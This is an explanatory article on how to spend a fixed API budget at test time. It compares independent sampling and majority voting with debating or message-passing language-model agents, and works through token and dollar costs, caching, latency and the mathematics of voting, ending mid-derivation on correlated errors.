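# Independent sampling versus communicating agents under a fixed API budget: cost, latency and accuracy in test-time scaling

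## Two ways to spend a fixed budget on one problem

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a language model answers a question, without changing the model's weights, to get a better answer. Many users buy this computation through an API, an interface that charges for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads or writes. Someone with a fixed budget for one hard problem can spend it in two broad ways. For example, they could buy eight separate attempts and use a short program to compare the final answers, or buy four attempts and the messages passed between them as they run.

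Independent attempts are simple to run, can all run at once, and cannot spread mistakes to one another. However, they also cannot share correct results. An attempt that goes wrong at its third step builds every later step on the error, even when another attempt has already found the correct value. Exchanging messages can correct such errors, but writing and reading them uses tokens, and they can spread errors as easily as corrections. Experiments on this trade-off have produced conflicting results. *ExComm* (2026), a study of one message-passing method, found that four communicating agents matched or beat eight independent ones at lower API cost, while other experiments have found that agents who exchange answers do no better than a plain vote.

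### Attempts, votes and verifiers

A trajectory is one complete attempt at a problem, including the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer. The model instance that produces it is a solver agent. Each solver agent works in its own context, which is the text the model has as input at a given moment. Most agents in this literature run a tool loop, in which the model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool such as a Python interpreter or a web search, reads the result, and repeats until it has an answer. Researchers often call this a ReAct loop, from "reasoning" and "acting".

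Each agent in *ExComm* keeps a to-do list and a document of the facts it has gathered. In each step, it picks a task from the list, runs the tool loop on it, updates the facts with the result, and revises the list if necessary. The gap between steps is a natural place to insert a message.

A small question that the same paper uses as an illustration shows how the ways of choosing an answer differ. What is the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8? The candidates are 24, 48, 72 and 96, so the answer is 96. Suppose five trajectories return 96, 72, 72, 96 and 72, because three of them stopped one multiple too early.

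A majority vote returns the most frequent final answer, here 72, which is wrong. The vote requires no knowledge of the subject and costs almost nothing, but it returns the correct answer only when that answer is the most frequent.

Best-of-N draws N samples and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. The scorer is a verifier if it checks the candidates themselves, as unit tests do for code or a proof checker does for a proof. For the toy question, a few lines of Python could give a candidate zero unless 6 and 8 both divide it, and otherwise score it by its size. Best-of-5 then returns 96, although only two of the five trajectories found it. Real contest problems rarely have such a check, since scoring a candidate usually means solving the problem again.

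The third common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. If s of n recorded trajectories are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the share of all k-sized selections that contain no correct trajectory. With n = 5 and s = 2, pass@1 is 0.4, pass@2 is 0.7 and pass@3 is 0.9. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, apply the same formula to games under the name best@k, because a game reveals for itself whether a player has won.

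In the example, pass@5 is 1 but the majority vote scores 0. So a paper that reports pass@k for independent samples measures something very different from a paper that reports voting accuracy, even if both drew the same samples. Pass@k is also the upper limit for any method that only selects among finished trajectories. Communicating agents can exceed that limit because communication changes the trajectories themselves.

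### From no contact to full contact

Communication here means any step in which the model call that continues or completes one trajectory reads content from another. A program that counts final answers does not qualify. Independent sampling with a vote or a verifier is therefore the extreme case, with no communication between trajectories.

With slightly more communication, the attempts stay separate until they finish, and then a model reads them all once and writes a combined answer. This is the smallest form of mixture-of-agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., 2026) describes the general form, which has several layers. Proposer models write solutions in the first layer. In each middle layer, the proposers read the previous layer's solutions and write new ones, so adding layers adds communication. A single aggregator then writes the final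 answer. On the toy question, an aggregator might notice that 96 passes the same test as 72 and is larger, and overrule the majority of three, or it might side with them.

Targeted communication starts earlier, while the agents are solving the problem, but keeps each message narrow. In *ExComm*, a separate module compares the agents' documents of facts after every step and looks for contradictory claims. The agents never read each other's documents directly. The module would find 96 in one document and 72 in another, test both numbers in Python, and send the verdict only to the agents that disagree. Those agents add the verdict to their documents without deleting anything, in case the module is wrong.

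In a debate, every agent answers, reads the other agents' answers, and revises its own over a set number of rounds. A majority vote over the last round often decides the final answer. Four agents debating for two rounds write eight answers, as many as eight independent samples, but each second-round call must also read what the other agents wrote. Wunderlich and colleagues note that the amount to read grows with every round because debaters keep the earlier exchanges in their context, whereas adding a layer to a mixture-of-agents does not lengthen each model's context.

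In the setup with the most communication, agents share a workspace. Park and colleagues launch identical agents in one container, a sealed computing environment with a common file system. Each agent has its own context and scratch directory, and all of them can write to a log that nobody can erase. Other shared files record the approaches agents have adopted, the evidence against them, and the scores. There are no assigned roles or rounds. An agent claims a numbered slot, declares an approach different from those already taken, and posts findings whenever it makes notable progress. Each agent is instructed to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep one meaningful variation of its own. The materials they share include working code and records of failure, which a debate over final answers would leave out.

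This line orders methods by how much the agents communicate, but the methods also differ in when communication happens. In their original form, debate and mixture-of-agents refine existing answers, while targeted messages and shared workspaces act while the agents are still exploring. *ExComm* also tests debate and mixture-of-agents, but in versions modified to run in the middle of the solving process, so its scores don't measure the original protocols.

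Two other techniques often appear as comparisons but don't fall on the line between independent sampling and communicating agents. In self-refinement, or sequential revision, a single agent criticizes and rewrites its own work. Tree search branches one attempt into several and prunes the branches that look weak.

The main protocols are recent. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a majority vote over sampled chains of reasoning, in a 2023 paper. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate the same year, with three agents and two rounds. Junlin Wang and colleagues added mixture-of-agents in 2024. Wunderlich and colleagues observe that the debate and mixture-of-agents papers compared their methods with single-model baselines. That left open whether spending the same computation on more independent samples and a vote would have worked just as well.

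### AIME, GAIA and AppWorld

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong US high-school students, with two versions a year of 15 problems each. *MAS-OPD* (2026) explains that every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a script can grade it. The format also suits voting, since two answers either match or do not. Vals AI's *AIME* page puts the median human score at between 4 and 6 problems out of 15. One problem in a year's set of 30 is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a lead of three or four points amounts to about one problem.

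GAIA, short for General AI Assistants, tests how well AI systems use tools. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, it has 466 questions that are simple for people but require browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on GAIA describes three levels. Level 1 usually takes one tool or a short chain of reasoning, Level 2 combines several tools over several steps, and Level 3 needs long plans with many intermediate actions. Each question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. Answers are graded by near-exact match.

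In AppWorld, an agent carries out everyday requests in simulated apps, such as those for messages, payments and shopping, by writing code that calls the apps' APIs. Tests then check the state of the apps' data afterward. Many of these tasks have no short final answer for a simple majority vote to count.

The strongest models now score so close to 100% on AIME that it can measure almost no difference between them. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the 2024 and 2025 problems, recorded a top score of 98.13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as of April 2026, and has since stopped testing new releases on the benchmark. On the 2026 contest, Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.2-FP8* reports 99.2% for its own open model, which is less than one missed problem in 30, and 98.3% for GPT-5.5. Evaluators have moved to harder problems. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, retired the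 contest problems from their MathArena platform because models had saturated them and might have seen them in training. They now compare models on questions from new research papers, where GPT-6.1 Sol leads with an expected score of 80.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

GAIA scores are a little harder to interpret, because the leaders are mostly systems that combine several models. The top entry on the *GAIA Leaderboard*, from June 2026, scores 93.36% on the test questions. Its components include two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so its score probably understates what a system built on late-2026 models could do. The best agent in the Princeton group's own runs reaches 79.2%. An older result suggests how much independent sampling helps on these questions. Steel.dev reports that OpenAI's Deep Research agent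 scored 67.36% with one attempt and 72.57% with agreement across 64 samples, a gain of about five points.

Much of the evidence on communicating agents comes from models far below this level. The table compares the single-agent scores in *ExComm* with the top scores from Vals AI and the *GAIA Leaderboard*. Only the large gaps are meaningful, because the set-ups differ. The agents in *ExComm* had a code interpreter on AIME, and search and file tools as well on GAIA, while Vals AI gave its models no tools. *ExComm* also used a 50-question sample for GAIA's lower two levels.

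| Benchmark | One Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent | One Qwen3.5-4B agent | Top score by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 76.9% | 98.1% (both years pooled) |
| AIME 2025 | 46.1% | 60.0% | 98.1% (both years pooled) |
| GAIA Level 1 | 35.8% | 53.7% | 97.9% |
| GAIA Level 2 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 91.8% |
| GAIA Level 3 | 5.9% | 16.4% | 87.8% |

Weaker models can make comparisons between methods more informative. If a single attempt succeeds 98% of the time, eight independent attempts and four communicating ones will both score close to 100%, so the comparison can't show which method is better. Park and colleagues make this point about ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, although GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on the games, because they wanted a model that still had room to improve. Wunderlich and colleagues measured how the gain from extra computation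 depends on starting accuracy. They sorted 1,000 multiple-choice questions by how often Llama 3.1 70B solved them in single attempts, then spent 15 to 20 times the computation of one attempt, averaged over all the methods they tested. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points from 94.4% on the easy questions and by 9.0 points from 8.4% on the hard ones.

So a gain of six or seven points on AIME with Flash-Lite is weak evidence of what a frontier model would gain on AIME. It is better evidence about problems that a frontier model fails as often as Flash-Lite fails AIME, though even there we would be assuming that the result transfers. A stronger model may make different mistakes, and if its parallel attempts tend to share them, a method that works by spotting disagreements will find fewer of them.

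The low scores also raise the option of buying a better model, which comparisons of sampling and communication tend to leave out. Vals AI lists Flash-Lite at $0.40 per million output tokens and the open model GPT OSS 120B at $0.60. GPT OSS 120B averages 92.6% on the two AIME years in single attempts without tools, more than any method in *ExComm* achieved on either year with Flash-Lite, even with eight agents. For a buyer whose problems look like AIME, the choice of model matters more than the choice between voting and exchanging messages. The latter choice becomes important on problems that the best affordable model still gets wrong.

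## How cost and waiting time are counted

A fair test of agents that exchange messages against voting gives both the same budget, which could be measured in calls, tokens, dollars or minutes. The choice of unit changes the test a great deal. Suppose five agents debate for three rounds. Two researchers could both truthfully report a matched budget, even though one matched the number of agents and compared the debate with a vote over 5 samples, while the other matched total tokens and may have used 35 samples or more.

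### Six resources and a one-way test

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, which tracks six resources separately to keep such comparisons fair.

| Resource | What goes into the count |
|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Tokens the model generates in its reasoning or scratchpad, over all calls |
| Total tokens | All input and output tokens, including repeated messages and instructions |
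| Dollars | API spending |
| Latency | Either the summed time of all calls or the time that passes on the critical path |
| Independent samples | Separate trajectories drawn and combined, not the number of model calls |
| Tool calls | Uses of compilers, unit tests, search engines and other outside tools |

PACE does not add these resources into one score. Before seeing any results, researchers name the resources they will match, and they log the others. Each entry then records whether the experiment enforced equality, matched the resource approximately, measured a difference, or did not report it. Researchers cannot use an unreported resource to support a claim of equal or lower cost.

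Two methods this different can't be equal on all six counts, so PACE uses a directional rule. It credits communication with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of every matched resource, and rules a gain out only if the baseline used no more of any of them. For example, the first round of a five-agent debate already contains five independent answers, so a vote over those five costs less than the whole debate. If the vote scores as well or better, the extra rounds produced no gain. If the debate scores higher, the result is undetermined, because a vote over more samples might have matched it.

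The main result of *ExComm* can be read the same way. Eight independent agents cost more than four communicating ones, so wherever the four score higher, the result counts under the rule as a gain over that baseline, at least when cost is measured in dollars. A tie is harder to interpret because, although it shows that the four save money relative to eight independent agents, four or five independent agents might have matched that score too. Testing this requires a cheaper baseline.

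The rule matters because a communicating system nearly always uses more computation than a single attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits the difference between the two into two parts:

$$p_A - p_G = \big[p_A - f(B)\big] + \big[f(B) - p_G\big]$$

Here $p_A$ is the accuracy of the communicating system, $p_G$ is the accuracy of one attempt, and $f(B)$ is the best accuracy that any method without communication can reach on the system's budget $B$. The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of extra computation. If one attempt scores 60%, a debate scores 68%, and the best method without communication scores 70% on the same budget as the debate, then the debate's 8-point gain over one attempt is a 10-point gain from computation minus a 2-point loss from coordination.

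Nobody knows $f(B)$ exactly. The measured accuracy of a vote is only a lower limit on it, since a larger vote, a longer chain of reasoning or some mixture of the two could do better. Communicating agents that score below a vote costing no more therefore fall short of $f(B)$, but agents that score above the vote may still fall short of it.

### A debate measured in samples

To find how many independent samples use as many tokens as one debate, suppose the prompt contains $c$ tokens and each answer $\ell$ tokens. One sample then uses $c + \ell$ tokens. A debate of $K$ agents over $T$ rounds makes $KT$ calls. Across these calls, reading the prompt and writing answers uses $KT(c+\ell)$ tokens.

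From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest answers of its $K-1$ peers. Each of these $T-1$ rounds therefore adds $K(K-1)\ell$ tokens of reading. Dividing the total by the size of one sample gives the equivalent number of samples:

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

The ratio $r$ is the answer's share of one sample's tokens. With five agents, three rounds, and a prompt as long as an answer, $r$ is 0.5 and

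$$k = 15 + 2 \times 5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 35.$$

If every agent instead rereads all $K$ messages from every earlier round, including its own, the number becomes

$$k_{\text{full}} = KT + \tfrac{1}{2}K^2\,T(T-1)\,r = 15 + 37.5 = 52.5.$$

The count grows in proportion to the number of rounds if agents read only the previous round, and roughly with the square of that number if they reread everything. Extending this debate from three rounds to six raises the count from 35 to 80 samples in the first case and from 52.5 to 217.5 in the second.

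A real debate can use fewer tokens than the example. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds and used 19,571 tokens per question. That is about as many as 22 samples of 874 tokens each, which the formula gives when $r$ is a little under 0.2. A vote over five samples, one for each agent, would have used less than a quarter of the debate's tokens.

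The formula assumes that peers read everything an agent wrote, which is often untrue of reasoning models. If an agent reads a 1,000-token prompt, thinks for 9,000 tokens, and sends its peers a 1,000-token answer, the message is only 1/11 of the sample. Replacing $r$ with 1/11 reduces the cost of the five-agent, three-round debate from 35 samples to 18.6.

Cost also depends on which agents read which answers. With five agents, sending every answer to every peer produces 20 readings per round. A central module that reads one document from each agent, as in *ExComm*, produces 5, plus the readings of whatever it sends back. The smallest form of mixture-of-agents, with five proposers and one aggregator, uses six calls and five readings. At $r = 0.5$, it costs only as much as 8.5 samples.

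### From tokens to dollars

API providers charge more for output, the tokens a model writes, than for input, the tokens it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* table lists $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google has charged $1.50 and $7.50 for a Gemini model built for speed, with thinking tokens included in the output price. In all three cases, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

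If the prompt and each answer in the same debate are 1,000 tokens long, an answer costs 4 cents to write at the Fable 5.2 price. It costs 0.8 cents for each peer to read it, so the four peers together add 3.2 cents, or 80% of the writing cost. With six agents, having all five peers read a message would cost as much as writing it, despite the lower rate for input tokens.

Over the whole debate, the agents write 15 answers for $0.60, read the prompt 15 times for $0.12, and read 40 peer answers for $0.32. The total is $1.04, as much as 21.7 independent samples at 4.8 cents each. If the agents reread all earlier messages, that reading costs $0.60 instead of $0.32, and the total rises to $1.32, or 27.5 samples.

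The size of the matching vote therefore depends on what the researcher holds equal:

| What is held equal | Samples if agents read the previous round | Samples if agents reread everything |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 5 | 5 |
| Model calls | 15 | 15 |
| Dollars at Fable 5.2 list prices | 21.7 | 27.5 |
| Total tokens | 35 | 52.5 |

Comparing voting and debate at equal total tokens favors voting if the budget is in dollars, because it counts input tokens the same as output tokens even though input tokens are cheaper. Comparing them at an equal number of agents or calls favors debate.

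Caching makes token counts an even less reliable guide to dollar cost. When a new call begins with text that the provider has recently processed, the provider can reuse its earlier work and charge less. Cached input for Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, which is 2.5% of the normal price. The figure is 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 10% for the Gemini model, which also has a storage fee. Storing the text costs extra at first. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a price of 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage.

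In the best case, all five debaters read the same messages in the same order, so one call stores them and the other four reuse them. This cuts the cost of rereading from $0.60 to about $0.11. The first call must store the text before the others start, which can add some waiting time. If all five calls start together, each may be billed at full price. Independent samples can also share a cached prompt, but they have less repeated text to save on.

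Agents that use tools depend on caching even when they work alone, because every step rereads the earlier context. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its context, it rereads 380,000 tokens. That costs $3.04 at Fable 5.2's normal input price and about 8 cents at the cached price. Messages from other agents can reduce this saving if they alter a shared document near the beginning of the context, because the model must then process everything after the change again at the normal price. Adding a message at the end avoids this because the earlier text stays the same.

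Very long prompts may carry a surcharge. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, and applies the higher rates to the entire request. Suppose each of five agents has a 60,000-token record of its work. An agent can read its own record at the standard price, but an agent that reads all five has a 300,000-token prompt, which costs $6 instead of $3 before any caching discount. Anthropic has no such surcharge on its recent models.

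Prices can change with the time of day. *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026) reproduces DeepSeek's prices for its V4-Pro model, which double during seven busy hours each weekday. The same experiment could cost $10 in the evening and $20 the next morning. A paper that reports only dollars will therefore be hard to compare with later work. If it also reports input, cached and output tokens separately, readers can recalculate the cost at any price.

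### Adding the cost of tools

Agents that search the web incur search fees on top of token charges. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, plus the normal token price for the results the model reads. Anthropic estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens, which cost 2 cents to read with Fable 5.2, so reading a page can cost more than the search that found it. With a cheaper model, the search costs more than the reading. One cent buys 250 output tokens from Fable 5.2 and 20,000 from GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's table.

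Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, put both kinds of spending into one measure. For a question $x$,

$$C(x) = c_{\text{token}}(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)\,P_i$$

where $c_{\text{token}}$ is the cost of all input, cached and output tokens, $c_i$ is the number of calls to tool $i$, and $P_i$ is the price of one call. The group, mostly at Google, used it to study agents with a search tool and a browsing tool.

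Their experiments show why a spending limit is a poor measure of actual spending. They gave a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent hard web-search questions and capped how often it could use each tool. Raising the cap from 10 uses to 100 increased the cost only from 5.2 to 9.9 cents per question, because the agent usually stopped after about 14 searches. Accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.6%. When they instead kept the cap at 10 and showed the agent how many uses it had left, accuracy reached 12.8% at 6.8 cents per question.

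Two methods with the same cap can thus spend different amounts. The last result also complicates comparisons between communicating and independent agents, because a communication protocol often gives agents information about their progress, remaining steps or the state of the task. If only the communicating agents receive this information, some of their gain may come from better pacing rather than from their peers' findings.

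Liu and colleagues built a fuller method on the same idea, called Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling (BATS). The agent takes its remaining tool uses into account when planning and records completed and failed steps to avoid repeating them. When it proposes an answer, a checking step determines whether it searches further, tries another approach or accepts the answer. A related Google method, CATS, divides resources between following one line of search further and opening several at once. Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* that CATS achieved higher accuracy with fewer tool calls and at lower total cost on search-heavy benchmarks.

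Daruki and colleagues also point out that parallel attempts raise costs by repeating tool calls. At the prices above, eight agents that each make 15 searches and read 5 pages would spend $1.20 on searches and $0.80 on reading. Many of those searches would probably be near-duplicates, and agents that share what they find could skip some of them. A comparison that counts only tokens would miss part of that saving.

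Running code is usually a smaller expense. OpenAI charges 3 cents for a 20-minute session in its smallest container, and Anthropic gives 1,550 free hours a month, then charges 5 cents an hour. On AIME problems, where the only tool is often a Python interpreter, tokens will make up most of the cost unless the model is very cheap.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

Latency has two common definitions, which can rank the same two methods differently. Summed time is the total duration of all calls, as if they ran one after another. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and it determines how long the user waits.

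Suppose eight independent attempts take 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 90, 100 and 140 seconds, for a total of 680 seconds. If they all start together, the vote can take place after 140 seconds.

Suppose four agents work in three rounds, each covering about a third of an attempt, and exchange messages only after all four have finished a round.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
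| A | 20 s | 25 s | 20 s | 65 s |
| B | 25 s | 20 s | 40 s | 85 s |
| C | 30 s | 50 s | 25 s | 105 s |
| D | 45 s | 25 s | 30 s | 100 s |
| Slowest in the round | 45 s | 50 s | 40 s | 135 s |

Each round lasts until its slowest agent finishes, and a different agent is slowest each time, so the rounds take 135 seconds in total even though no agent works for more than 105. Two message exchanges of 5 seconds each bring the wait to 145 seconds. The summed time is 365 seconds, little more than half that of the eight independent attempts, but the user waits slightly longer.

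Larger groups are more likely to be delayed by a slow member, often called a straggler. If one call in ten is slow, a round with four agents has a 34% chance of including at least one slow call, and a round with sixteen has an 81% chance. Voting can sometimes avoid the delay. If the first five of the eight attempts agree, the other three cannot change the result, so the program can cancel them and stop at 80 seconds. A synchronized team can skip a straggler only by continuing without its findings.

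But eight calls can't always run at once, because providers limit how many requests a customer can make. Anthropic's limits depend on the customer's usage tier. If an account can run only four requests at a time, the four communicating agents still finish in 145 seconds, but the eight independent attempts take 215 seconds if they start in the order listed above. A paper that reports waiting time therefore needs to state how many calls ran at once.

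The example also assumes that the agents exchange messages partway through a single attempt. In an ordinary debate, each round produces a complete new answer, so three rounds take about three times as long as a vote, no matter how many samples the vote includes.

Measured seconds depend on the hardware and on how busy the provider is. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *ThreadWeaver* by measuring latency in tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, to outline independent subtasks where possible, work on them in parallel threads that have no access to each other's text, and then continue from the combined text. Token latency is the number of tokens along the critical path, which is the longest path through this process. For a model that reasons in a single sequence, it equals the total number of tokens.

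Across six mathematics benchmarks, ThreadWeaver had a mean token latency of 13,200, compared with 15,100 for the version that reasoned in sequence, and almost the same accuracy (71.9% against 72.2%). On AIME 2024, its longest path was 16,900 tokens, 13% shorter than the sequential version's 19,400, but all its threads together generated 21,100 tokens, about 9% more. On AIME 2025, the average speedup was only 3%, apparently because those problems divide less easily into independent parts.

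Lian and colleagues also timed 50 problems from MATH500, a set of competition questions. Running threads in parallel on four graphics processors took 142 seconds on average, compared with 162 seconds for working in sequence on one. That is a speedup of 1.14, while the speedup in token latency on the full benchmark was 1.23. Token latency is good for comparing the structure of two methods, but it will usually underestimate the wait because it leaves out the time needed to start threads and join their results. For agents with tools, it would also leave out the time spent waiting for a search engine or a program.

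The speedup is small because most of the reasoning still happens in sequence. By Amdahl's law, a general limit on parallel computing, a task that is 80% sequential can run at most 1.25 times faster, no matter how many threads share the rest. Threads of unequal length reduce the gain further, just as agents that finish at different times do in a synchronized round.

### Paying for speed

Providers also offer faster responses at a higher price. Fable 5.2's fast mode costs twice the normal price per token and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. In the example above, it could cut the four agents' 135 seconds of work to 54. A team that saves money by using fewer agents could spend the savings on fast mode.

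Anthropic and OpenAI both take 50% off for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. Independent single-call samples suit this because they can all go into one batch. A debate needs a new batch for every round, and an agent that uses the customer's own tools may need one for every step. Anthropic does not offer the discount for its managed agents, whose sessions depend on what happened earlier.

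Other discounts apply to individual requests, so communicating agents can use them, but each round of communication adds another delay. Microsoft's *Use Flex processing with Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models (preview)* (2026) describes half-price processing for work that can tolerate slower responses. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* listing, OpenAI also takes 30% off requests that it may complete within two hours and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. Any number of independent samples could share one eight-hour window, while a three-round debate might need three windows, or a full day. With no deadline and a half-price batch, the $1.04 that the five-agent debate costs at normal rates would buy about 43 independent samples.

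## What theory predicts about more samples and about communication

Prices determine how many attempts a budget buys, but the accuracy those attempts add depends mainly on whether a verifier can check the answers. If it can, one correct attempt is enough; otherwise, the correct answer has to win a vote.

### Repeated attempts with a verifier

Suppose one attempt solves a problem with probability $p$, and a verifier recognizes a correct solution. All of $k$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of success is

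$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.3$, one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, two succeed 51% of the time and six succeed 88% of the time.

A buyer may have several solvers to choose from, such as a single model call, a long agent run or a team of communicating agents. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a rule for dividing a fixed budget among them. Let solver $i$ cost $c_i$ per run and succeed with probability $p_i$, and let the buyer run it $k_i$ times. The chance that every run fails is the product of all the terms $(1-p_i)^{k_i}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the buyer wants to maximize

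$$\sum_i k_i\,[-\ln(1-p_i)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i c_i \le C.$$

Each run of solver $i$ adds a fixed amount to the first sum and takes a fixed amount from the budget $C$. A dollar moved from a solver that adds less per dollar to one that adds more always raises the total. The best plan therefore spends everything on the solver with the largest log failure per dollar:

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

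This argument lets the buyer purchase fractions of a run, so it is a good approximation only when the budget covers many runs.

If a model call costs 5 cents and succeeds 30% of the time, and an agent run costs 30 cents and succeeds 70% of the time, the call scores 0.357/0.05, or 7.1 per dollar, and the agent run scores 1.204/0.30, or 4.0. The price of one agent run buys six calls, which have an 88% chance of at least one success, so the agent run would need a success rate above 88% to be worth the money. In Dong and Shigida's own experiment on Codeforces programming problems, repeated calls also solved more problems per dollar than agent runs.

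The same comparison applies to a communicating team. Suppose four agents each make one of these 5-cent attempts, and their messages cost another 5 cents in total. The team costs as much as five independent attempts, which succeed 83% of the time. Four attempts without messages succeed 76% of the time, so the messages have to add 7 percentage points to match a fifth attempt.

The rule also helps decide when to stop a run. Later steps of an agent run tend to cost more than earlier ones because the context keeps growing. Suppose an agent has a 45% chance of success by the time it has spent 10 cents, and 70% by 30 cents. Three independent 10-cent runs cost the same as one 30-cent run, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 83%.

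Another common measure is $c/p$, the average amount a buyer spends retrying until an attempt succeeds, which Erol and colleagues call the cost of pass. It nearly agrees with log failure per dollar when $p$ is small, but the two can rank reliable solvers differently. If the 30-cent agent run succeeded 95% of the time, its cost of pass would be 32 cents, against 17 cents for the simple call. With exactly 30 cents to spend, though, the agent would succeed 95% of the time, against 88% for repeated simple calls. The cost of pass suits a buyer who has no spending limit and can check each attempt before paying for the next, while log failure per dollar suits a fixed budget.

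These predictions assume independent attempts, a known $p$ and a verifier that makes no mistakes. The second assumption is the hardest to meet, because $p$ belongs to one problem and a benchmark score is an average over many. A model with 30% average accuracy might solve 30% of the problems every time and the rest never. Six calls would then still solve only 30% of the problems, whereas setting $p = 0.3$ for every problem predicts 88%.

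Differences between problems can also make a mixture of solvers the best use of a budget, as Dong and Shigida acknowledge. Suppose solver A succeeds on 60% of its attempts at geometry problems and never at algebra, solver B succeeds on 50% of its attempts at algebra and never at geometry, and both cost the same. On an even mix of problems, one attempt by each solves 55%, while two attempts by A solve 42%, even though A has the higher average success rate.

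An imperfect verifier limits accuracy, however many attempts the buyer makes. If it accepts 5% of wrong solutions and the buyer keeps the first solution it accepts, the result is correct at most 90% of the time when $p = 0.3$. On a harder problem with $p = 0.01$, the limit is 17%, because wrong solutions outnumber correct ones 99 to 1.

### The answer a vote converges to

Without a verifier, more samples help only if the correct answer is already the model's most likely one. The table covers a question to which a model gives only two answers, one right and one wrong. It shows what happens when the right answer is more likely than the wrong one and when it is less likely.

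| Samples | Vote accuracy if each sample is right 60% of the time | Vote accuracy if each sample is right 40% of the time | pass@k if each sample is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 92% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | over 99.9% |

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the vote's chance of being right falls to zero whenever some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one.

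The correct answer can win with less than half the votes. If a model gives it 35% of the time and spreads its mistakes over ten other answers at 6.5% each, a vote over many samples will almost always be right. Voting should therefore work better when mistakes are scattered, as they can be among the thousand possible answers on AIME, than when most of them are the same wrong answer.

The speed of convergence depends on the lead of the most common answer over the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that a vote over $K$ samples returns the most common of $m$ possible answers:

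$$1-(m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the lead, measured as a difference in probability. Because it appears squared, halving the lead quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. A vote therefore needs few samples when the model clearly favors one answer and many when the question is close, which is where a buyer would most like help.

Average accuracy on a benchmark can stay the same even when accuracy on individual questions changes. If half the questions are like the 60% column in the table and half are like the 40% column, average accuracy stays at exactly 50% for any odd number of samples. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

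Pass@k has no such limit, since it rises toward 100% on any question the model has some chance of answering correctly. Results from the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition (AIMO 3) show the gap between voting and pass@k on hard problems. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level problems, with eight attempts per problem and a vote that gave confident attempts more weight. The model solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, and 42 in the best run. In an analysis posted by the competition's hosts, the same model's pass@20 was about 45.5 problems and its pass@100 was about 49.

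Part of that gap exists because 20 attempts are more likely than eight to include a correct answer. Nitarach attributes the rest to selection loss, in which a correct answer is among the attempts but a wrong one gets more votes. A better selector could recover some of these correct answers. Communication could too, if the one agent with the right answer persuaded the others, but it could also lead that agent to abandon the right answer.

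### Correlated errors

A common way to express the limits of voting is to count how many independent votes a group of correlated ones is worth. Give each of $n$ attempts a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is wrong. If the attempts are independent, the share of correct votes has variance $p(1-p)/n$. If the average correlation between two attempts is $\rho$, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

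Setting this equal to the variance of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

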